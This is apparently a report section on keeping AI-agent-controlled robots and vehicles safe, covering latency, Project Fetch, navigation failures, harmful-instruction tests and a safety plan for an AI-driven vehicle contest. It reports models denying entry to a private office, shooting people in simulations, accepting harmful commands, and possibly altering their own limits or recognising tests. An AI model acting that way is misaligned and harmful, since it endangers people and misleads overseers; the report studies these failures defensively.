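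Without extended reasoning, the models in Berman and colleagues' tests took about 2 to 8 seconds to answer a text message, and usually 5 to 15 seconds if it included images. With a high reasoning setting, some Claude models typically took 15 to 60 seconds and occasionally three minutes. Balancing a legged robot in real time requires a decision about every 12 milliseconds. The models took 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model worked. A real robot would have fallen over before the first answer arrived, so the balancing results show what faster models might do.

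A walking robot can stop and wait for each decision, or it can keep moving on an old one. Suppose that a decision takes 10 seconds and the robot walks at 1 m/s. If it keeps moving, it covers 10 metres based on a single picture. If every command expires after half a second, it covers only half a metre per decision, but a 10-metre trip takes 20 decisions and three and a half minutes. A team under time pressure would have a reason to let commands last longer.

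Faster models ease the problem. Hansen and Xu describe Gemini Robotics ER 2 as following continuous video and responding in under a second. But its average error was 0.96 seconds when it had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. In that time, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels almost half a metre. The model also sorted video frames into five stages of progress through a task with 57.4 per cent accuracy, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. A robot that misjudges its progress may start the next step while it is still holding something.

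The other solution is for the model to write a program in advance and let the robot run it at full speed. This works well for routine jobs. For example, Claude learned to align a laser by trial and error, then wrote a script that did it in one go. But while the script runs, no model checks each step, so any check for people or obstacles has to be built into the script or the machine.

### Code that works too well

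Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The company randomly divided them into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. The teams first steered their robots with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own control programs, and finally tried to make the robots find and fetch the ball autonomously.

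The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

The team without Claude was still trying to connect to its robot when Claude's team's robot came towards its table. Claude's team had ordered it to move forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, but the table was less than 5 metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone or anything.

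Anthropic blames the team's arithmetic. Claude had written much of the program, and the program did its job, since the robot moved as ordered. It lacked a check that the way was clear. If the table was 4 metres away and the robot had to stop a metre short, the longest safe command at 1 m/s was

(4 − 1) / 1 = 3 seconds

The robot carried a laser scanner, so a program could have measured the gap and repeated this calculation as the robot walked. A speed limit of 1 m/s would not have prevented the near miss, but it would have limited the damage from a worse mistake. If somebody had typed 3 m/s instead of 1, the robot would have been on course to travel 15 metres, with nine times the kinetic energy.

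A 15 kg robot dog walking at 1 m/s carries only about 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, a seventh as much as the 220-gram racing drone at full speed. That is why a person could safely grab the dog in this case, but an organiser couldn't do the same with a racing car or a running humanoid.

Nothing suggests that the wish to beat the other team caused the error, and one near miss in one day is too little evidence to estimate how often they happen. But the set-up resembled a contest in an important way, because the people at the table were within reach of a machine whose program they had not written and whose commands they couldn't see. They were also looking at their own screens.

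Another of the team's errors would matter more in a contest. Its program for tracking the robot's position worked, except that it plotted the coordinates the wrong way round. That wastes time when the coordinates are just displayed on a screen, but the same error in a geofence could move the boundary to the other side of the room.

Ten months later, Anthropic repeated most of the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report these times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed, along with how much code each wrote in total:

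| Who did the work | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 min | 1,136 |
| People with Claude | 181 min | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 min 35 s | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back.

A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. That approval may have been a weak safeguard. The model took about 12 minutes, including a fifth task, so anyone checking all its code as it appeared would have had to read more than 80 lines a minute. A person can't work out at that speed whether a robot will stop before it reaches a table, so something other than the reviewer has to keep the robot within its limits.

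One such place is the driver, the software that translates commands for a particular device. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* describes a common format for drivers that would let agents operate laboratory and factory equipment. Each driver produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples.

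This resembles the back-end that protected the TriFinger robots, in which the organisers' software ran between the contestants' programs and the motors. It should catch a command for an impossible speed. It wouldn't have caught the order in Project Fetch unless somebody had also programmed in the table's position.

### Misjudged distances and missing knowledge

Some of the clearest failures happened when Berman and colleagues let models steer a real robot dog. They had drawn a cross in the centre of the camera image to help Claude Opus 4.6 aim. The model detected a small rubbish bin, classed it as safely to the left of the cross, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged the bin a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

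In another test, the robot had to find a table marked with a blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, saw the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass. Someone stopped it before it hit. Older models sometimes walked the robot past the table while reporting that it was getting closer.

The models seem to do better with a plain number than with another picture to interpret. Colouring the picture by distance made little difference, and in a cluttered corridor Opus 4.6 still turned the robot towards the obstacles. A compass reading helped every model version the researchers tested on navigation tasks. For robot arms, a movable pointer that gave the object and distance at any spot raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. An ordinary distance sensor could supply the distance as a number, and it could also stop the robot without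 waiting for the model.

Newer models aren't always better at operating robots. In simulation, Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at correcting its own turns, but it scored 3 per cent when it had to reach a goal behind invisible walls, compared with 15 per cent for Opus 4.6. Glass doors could pose a similar problem for a real robot. A team that switches to a new model before a contest should therefore repeat its safety tests.

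Andon Labs's *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could direct a small wheeled robot on household errands, such as passing the butter, without help from a vision-language-action model (VLA). People using the same controls averaged 95 per cent, while the best model scored 40 per cent. DIGITIMES reports that robots fell down stairs and that models failed to recognise that their robot had wheels. A model may be able to explain that wheeled robots can't safely use stairs, but it must also apply that fact to the robot it is controlling.

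Those models are now more than a year old. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported results for newer models controlling a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task, from which it could keep only its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 attempts |
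|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package. But the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Models seem to have improved since Butter-Bench, though the two tests use different robots and tasks. The scores measure whether the robot finishes the job, so they are little evidence of how safe it is around people.

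*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models steered drones well but were poor at following the required procedure and ending the task. Failing to end the task can cause a collision, because a drone that has found its target can keep flying and hit it.

Models also lack information that someone in the room would notice at once. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in protein samples for software bugs until researchers explained the physical cause. In a contest, an agent might similarly mistake the effects of a loose wheel or a wet floor for a fault in its code, and keep restarting a machine that somebody ought to switch off.

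### Harmful instructions and harmful choices

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests separate knowing what is dangerous from acting on it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, ask whether models understand, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child shouldn't be handed hot coffee. A newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, puts the model in charge of a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists what the model has to do:

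- refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- trigger a protective stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keep the VLA from attempting tasks it is unlikely to manage
- ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It halted a humanoid robot when someone approached and restarted it once the area was clear. But the ranking doesn't show how often the model still misses someone. The automatic restart also calls for caution, because the area can look clear when someone is there but hidden from the cameras. The Cruise taxi moved off with a pedestrian underneath it after a similar misjudgement.

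Models that give safe answers in writing can behave much less safely when they control a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same six everyday situations, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but with the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to expose failures, so these rates don't predict what would happen in a real home.

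Researchers attribute much of the problem to models misunderstanding their surroundings. If a model fails to notice that the person asking for a knife is a toddler, training it to refuse dangerous requests from toddlers won't help much, but locking the knife drawer would.

In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Race officials couldn't rely on such an agent to tell them whether its machine had crossed a boundary, so they would need a position record that the agent doesn't write.

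Real robot arms have produced equally poor results. In September 2026, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three AI systems received five deliberately hazardous instructions. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one instruction. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model received each instruction 20 times, so that model refused that instruction every time and almost never refused the others. Its refusals seem to have depended heavily on the kind of danger.

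Downing (2026) is headlined *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, but the models refused in 22 of the 300 trials, which leaves at most 93 per cent unless an arm started a task before the model refused. The 97 per cent figure may describe only the worst of the three systems. One system, MolmoAct2, is built to produce movements and may have had no way to refuse in words. Excluding its share of the trials, the refusal rate would be about 11 per cent, which is still very low. Earlier models also accepted harmful commands. King's College London describes a study in which every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

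A model can also choose to harm someone without being told to. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package with a simulated robot that also carried a gun. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot him in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

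The protester scene is the closest of these tests to a contest, because a person stood between the robot and its goal. None of the three models shot anyone, which is encouraging but limited evidence. A model that shot someone in one run in ten would still have about a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 runs without shooting anyone. The models may also have recognised an obvious test. The simplest remedy is to leave the gun, and any other tool the task doesn't require, off the robot.

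### When several agents share the work

More than one AI agent may control a robot, with one planning while another writes code. Hansen and Xu also describe different kinds of robot working together in the same space. Agents that divide work like this may each leave the safety checks to another. For example, a planning model might rely on the vision-language-action (VLA) model to watch for people, while the VLA model only follows the plan. Making one agent responsible for safety could prevent this.

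In a contest, each team would have its own agent. If two robots from different teams reached a narrow gap at the same time, each agent would have a reason to send its robot through first, whereas a single agent directing both robots could send them through in turn.

Race control can do the same, provided the machines obey it. No test described here had rival language-model agents control physical machines in the same space, so their collision rate is unknown.

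An agent responsible for safety would also be slow if it ran on a language model. If it needs five seconds to assess a picture, it can reject a bad plan before the robot sets off, but a robot moving at 1 m/s will travel 5 metres before the agent can react to anything that happens on the way. In Project Fetch, the other team's table was less than 5 metres away.

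## How could a contest between AI agents with real equipment be made safe?

There seems to be no published test in which rival language-model agents drove heavy machines in the same space, so a safety plan has to draw on experience with racing cars, drones and single robots. Suppose two electric vehicles in a paved yard, 60 metres long and 40 wide, compete to move the most pallets in an hour. Each vehicle weighs 500 kg, has a top speed of 4 m/s (14 km/h) and has its own agent, which reads the cameras, plans a route and calls tools to drive, lift and lower.

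At full speed, an empty vehicle has 4,000 joules of kinetic energy, about 75 times as much as a 220-gram racing drone. Nobody could safely grab it the way the organiser of Project Fetch grabbed a robot dog. The worst injuries would probably happen if the vehicle pinned someone against a wall.

### Which layer can guard the fence

The geofence formula gives the distance from the fence at which a stop has to begin. With braking of 3 m/s² and a position error of up to 0.5 metres, the vehicle needs 4² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 2.7 metres to brake, whatever triggers the stop. The delay before braking makes the difference:

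| What triggers the stop | Delay | Distance before braking | Total margin | Yard left for full-speed driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 0.5 s | 2 m | 5.2 m | 61% |
| Official with a button | 2 s | 8 m | 11.2 m | 28% |
| The agent | 5 s | 20 m | 23.2 m | None |

Only the automatic stop leaves the vehicles a useful amount of space. An official could guard the fence if the vehicles kept to a strip in the middle, but would have to react within two seconds every time for an hour. An agent that takes five seconds to respond can't guard the fence, because the margins it would need along the two long sides add up to more than the width of the yard.

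Faster models will need less distance. One that responded in a second would need about 7 metres, less than the official would. But the boundary should still not depend on the agent, because an agent scored on pallets would have to give up points to stop.

The agent can choose routes, judge whether a load looks stable and ask for help. The official can deal with problems that develop over several seconds, such as a leaning stack or a vehicle that keeps stopping in the same place. Automatic controls need to limit speed, keep the vehicles within their boundaries and maintain the gap between them.

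The braking figure also has to hold when the vehicle is loaded. A 500 kg pallet doubles the mass, so the same braking force slows the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s², and the automatic margin grows to 7.8 metres. Stronger brakes could restore the 3 m/s² deceleration, but the pallet would then need a clamp, because with a friction coefficient of 0.3 it starts to slide at about 2.9 m/s².

### Keep people out, then limit the machines

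A fence comes first because it also protects people from faults that nobody has foreseen. It must be able to stop a vehicle, unlike the plastic snow fencing in DARPA's desert race. A two-tonne concrete block with a friction coefficient of 0.5 resists sliding with about 9,800 newtons. If it had to absorb all 4,000 joules, it would slide about 40 centimetres, or 80 with a loaded vehicle, so spectators should stand well behind it.

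The gate needs an interlock that stops both vehicles when someone opens the gate. The vehicles take up to 1.8 seconds to stop, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 3 metres in that time. A fenced passage a little longer than that, with the interlocked gate at its outer end, would keep a walker out of reach until the vehicles had stopped. Everyone who enters should take a key from the control panel, and the vehicles should be unable to restart until every key is back. That would prevent them from restarting with someone still in the way, as the Cruise taxi did.

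The next step is to put the speed and area limits in a separate controller between the agent's computer and the motors, like the back-end that protected the TriFinger robots. Drive commands should expire after half a second, which would have cut short the five-second command in Project Fetch. The controller should be on a network that neither agent can reach, because a language-model agent can write code and might otherwise change its own limits or send commands to its rival's vehicle.

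The controller should detect the vehicle's position independently of the agent, because a single error in a shared position estimate could take the vehicle past its boundary without the controller detecting it. For example, magnetic strips in the ground could mark the trigger line, with a sensor under each vehicle wired directly to the brakes.

Organisers are better placed than teams to supply this equipment, because a league that specifies the hardware also decides how much independent protection each car can have. *HALO* explains that the Virginia group could not use several sensors to outvote a faulty one, because its racing car had too few and the Indy rules forbade changes to the hardware.

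### Stop both vehicles together

When one vehicle halts, the other can run into it, as happened at Imola. If the two are driving towards each other at full speed and both stop automatically, each travels 4.7 metres before it comes to rest. With half a metre of position error for each vehicle, they need to be at least 10.3 metres apart when the stop begins.

With only two vehicles, the simplest rule is to stop both whenever either one halts. The controllers should send the stop signal directly to each other rather than through the agents, because an agent might take five seconds to react. Each controller should also stop its vehicle if it loses the other's heartbeat.

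One official should have authority over both vehicles, with a single button that stops them together. With a joint stop, officials at the Urban Challenge would not have had to choose whether to pause Knight Rider or Ben first. Two officials could trade places about every 20 minutes to prevent the kind of inattention that contributed to the Tempe crash.

The contest should restart only after the official has looked over the yard and agreed. The controllers should then discard every command sent before the stop, because an agent's plan may be out of date, as Ben's was.

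### Make stopping free and collisions costly

Both contest clocks should stop whenever the vehicles do, so that a team loses nothing by asking for a halt. An ELROB operator, by contrast, loses points for pressing the stop button. A slow model could exploit this rule by calling for stops to gain thinking time, but organisers could prevent that by suspending both agents until the restart.

Stops without a penalty create another loophole, because an agent could drive at the fence at full speed and rely on the controller to brake. A small score deduction each time the controller overrules a command would discourage this. The deduction can't delay the stop, because the controller brakes regardless of the score.

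Collisions need a larger penalty, but penalties have limits. Suppose a round trip takes three minutes, including ten seconds spent waiting for the rival at a crossing. An agent that waits moves 20 pallets an hour, and one that never waits moves 21. If each trip without waiting has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a collision, the chance over 21 trips is about 10 per cent. The penalty for a collision would have to exceed the reward for ten pallets to outweigh the one extra pallet an hour.

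If the agents are otherwise equal, though, the extra pallet decides the contest. Not waiting raises the chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent, even if every collision means disqualification. Only a further penalty worth four times the prize would make waiting the better choice:

0.9W − 0.1C = 0.5W, so C = 4W

W is the value of the prize and C is the penalty. Few contests could impose a penalty that large, so the controllers should let only one vehicle into the crossing at a time. Scoring can still discourage the many smaller risks that no controller measures.

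### Raise the speed in steps

The vehicles should start at 1 m/s. At that speed, each has 250 joules of kinetic energy when empty and needs a margin of only 1.2 metres. They can move up to 2, 3 and finally 4 m/s as they pass tests at each speed. Cars in the Las Vegas race similarly had to complete one pass before attempting a faster one.

If a stop works in all n tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. That upper limit is 5 per cent after 60 successful tests and 1 per cent after 300. At one test a minute, 300 tests take five hours, which is practical for a vehicle in a yard. The tests should include random commands, heavy loads and a disconnected radio.

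The two agents also need to practise together at low speed, to expose combinations of faults like the one that caused Skynet and Talos to collide. A team that changes its model should return to 1 m/s, since a newer model can be worse at some tasks.

Each controller should keep a record that its agent can't edit, because the agent may misreport its actions, as Claude Fable 5.1 did. The two records need synchronised clocks so that investigators don't have to guess at one vehicle's part in a crash, as MIT's team had to with the vehicle Caroline.

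Organisers should publish every contact and safety stop, along with the hours driven at each speed, so that others can calculate the accident rates that are missing for driverless racing. They should also publish the commands that the controllers blocked, because these show what an agent would have done without the limits.

### What standards and law already require

Makers of industrial machinery already have to think about much of this. ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, while the EU's Machinery Regulation is law. These are the most relevant rules as of December 2026:

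| Rule | Status | Relevance to the yard |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850, emergency stops | 2015 edition is current | Applies to nearly all machines |
| ISO 3691-4, driverless industrial trucks | Second edition, June 2023 | Closest match to the vehicles |
| ISO 10218-1, industrial robots | Third edition, February 2025 | Would cover an arm that loads pallets |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Covers autonomous mobile machines |
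| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | May cover the agents |

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850:2015) requires that a person be able to trigger an emergency stop with a single action. The stop must override all other functions and stay in effect until someone resets it, and resetting it must not start the machine. An emergency stop can't substitute for other safeguards. ISO has been reviewing the standard, but the 2015 edition remains current.

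ISO 13850 also requires a design in which nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. A contest that deducts points for each press works against that aim, even if the button meets the standard.

ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) comes closest to covering the yard vehicles. It distinguishes three zones: a confined zone closed to everyone, a restricted zone closed to unauthorised people, and a public zone open to anyone. It does not cover the hazards of trucks in public zones or on public roads, and it excludes remotely controlled trucks. It isn't obvious whether a truck driven by a language model in a distant data centre counts as remotely controlled.

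The American National Standards Institute's summary of *ISO 3691-4:2023* says that a truck's brakes should come on if it loses power or control of its speed or steering. The truck also has to be able to stop within the range at which it detects people. In the yard, a vehicle covers 4.7 metres while stopping from full speed, and someone walking towards it covers another 2.9 metres in that time. Its scanner would therefore have to detect people at least 7.6 metres away, or at least 2 metres away if the vehicle were travelling at 1 m/s.

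ISO's *Robotics* (2025), or ISO 10218-1, replaced a 2011 edition. It adds cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force some robots can exert, and has sections on limiting a robot's stopping time and distance. It assumes a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults. An arena where children play against a robot arm, as they did at the Moscow chess tournament, would not meet that assumption.

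The Machinery Regulation covers more of the plan. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by a French body that deals with occupational risks, says it will replace the EU's 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The text published by the European Union (2026) includes these requirements:

- A machine whose behaviour can evolve must stay within its defined task and movement space.
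- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment.
- A remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see where it is working.

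The joint stop goes beyond what the law requires. The Regulation requires stop controls on machines designed to work together to also stop related equipment if letting it continue would be dangerous. Rival vehicles are not designed to work together, and the Regulation also exempts driving from that group of rules and sets separate requirements for braking.

Publishing incidents also goes beyond what manufacturers are required to do. They must make it possible to record the safety decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year, but only so that national authorities can check whether a machine complies.

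The European Union's rules on AI in machinery are still unfinished. In July 2026 the EU moved this kind of AI out of most of the AI Act, its general law on AI, and told the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP points out that the effect of these requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

The amended AI Act counts a part as a safety component if its failure endangers people, even if the part isn't meant to prevent harm. An agent that drives a vehicle could meet that definition, although other conditions also determine whether a system is high-risk. Limits that work independently of the agent would support the argument that its failure doesn't endanger anyone.

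### Cost, false stops and lost realism

A small student team may not be able to afford safety-rated scanners and controllers. Organisers can spread the cost by supplying identical vehicles and reusing them each year. Industrial companies have also objected to some of the new legal requirements. CECIMO, which represents the European machine-tool industry, warns in its *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) that people might interpret and apply some of the Machinery Regulation's requirements differently because they have to fit with other new laws. This is a reasonable argument for clearer rules, but it does little to justify letting a contest agent reach its rival's controls.

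False stops cause more trouble in larger contests. Suppose each vehicle has one false alarm an hour and every alarm stops all vehicles for a minute. A contest with two vehicles would lose two minutes an hour, which hardly matters. A contest with twenty would lose 20 minutes, and organisers would feel pressure to make the detectors less sensitive. A better response is to stop only the vehicle with the alarm and those near it, and slow the others.

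Tight limits also make a contest less realistic. If an agent never meets a person in the yard, organisers learn almost nothing about how it would behave around one. They can move dummies into the vehicles' path and record what the agents do, with the controller ready to brake. The results could still overstate an agent's safety if it recognises the test.

### Could trained caution replace outside limits?

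Limits also fail to prevent some accidents, which is the best argument for training agents to be careful. A vehicle can stay under its speed limit and inside its fence while pulling the bottom pallet out of a stack. No ordinary scanner would detect the mistake, but a good model might predict that the stack would fall. A careful agent would also trigger fewer emergency stops and could still help prevent harm where nobody can build a fence.

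Trained caution is hard to verify, because safe behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. It didn't for the air hockey programs or Claude Haiku 5.5. The Virginia group avoided deep learning in its safety system because, as *HALO* explains, deep-learning programs are black boxes that can't guarantee safety.

Testing can't easily show that an AI agent is safe. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in a million encounters, testers would need about three million encounters without a dangerous mistake. Even that result would apply only to situations like the ones they tested. By contrast, engineers can inspect a brake relay and work out what happens when a wire breaks.

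Organisers should therefore train agents to be cautious, but set speeds and distances as if the agents were not cautious at all. How often the controller has to intervene is then a useful measure of the training. If one model triggers 50 interventions an hour and another triggers two, the second is probably more careful, but neither number shows that the vehicle would be safe without its controller.

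### When the rivals are companies

Rival delivery companies could send similar vehicles down the same street without a race director or an agreed finishing time. Gan and Labi caution that differences between racetracks and roads, and between racing cars and ordinary ones, limit how far lessons from racing apply to traffic. Commercial competition also differs from racing in who has authority, who pays for mistakes and who is at risk.

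On private land, the owner can do the race director's job. A port or warehouse can require every company's vehicles to accept its stop signal and speed limits, and refuse entry to any that fail a test. On a public street, each company can usually stop only its own machines. Police can order a vehicle to stop, but they don't have a signal that stops every company's fleet. Regulators could require one, although it would need strong protection, since anyone who broke into the system could block a city's streets.

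Stops also cost money. Suppose a more sensitive detector causes 20 extra stops a day per vehicle and prevents one serious injury a year for every 100 vehicles. If each stop costs the company €1, the extra stops cost €7,300 a year per vehicle. If an injury costs the company €200,000, the detector saves only €2,000 a year per vehicle, and the company would gain by making the detector less sensitive. If an injury cost €1 million, the detector would save €10,000 a year per vehicle, which is more than the stops cost.

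A company that accepts the €7,300 cost can also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A minimum standard for all companies removes the rival's advantage, and so does liability that makes each company pay the full cost of the injuries it causes. Liability deters a company less when it is about to run out of money, because the company has little left to lose.

Companies have some reasons for caution that contestants lack. They depend on repeat customers and permission to operate, and Cruise recalled 950 cars after one accident. But rare faults occur far more often in large fleets. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, the chance of it occurring in a contest where two vehicles each drive for ten hours is 0.2 per cent. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day, it would occur about 365 times a year.

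The people in the street have not agreed to take part. Contest staff can read the rules, stay behind the fence and go home if they dislike the risk, but a child on a pavement has none of these options and gains nothing from a faster delivery. It would be wrong to treat bystanders' exposure to harm as an accepted part of competition, as a racing driver might treat his own.

An enclosed zone also can't be used on public streets, so safety there depends mainly on detecting people and driving slowly. If someone could step out from behind a parked van 1 metre ahead, a vehicle with the yard vehicles' brakes and half-second delay could stop in time only at 1.4 m/s or less, a normal walking pace. It could go faster where it had a clear view, but if a company set one higher speed for the whole route, the vehicle couldn't stop in time for someone who stepped out that close.

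Standards for this setting are less settled. ISO 3691-4 refers makers of trucks for public zones to ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal-care robots. ISO's *Robotics*, the planned replacement for ISO 13482, is in final draft and covers service robots in personal and commercial use. Traffic law will still have to determine which vehicle gives way when two companies' agents meet at a narrow gap, because each agent has a reason to go first.
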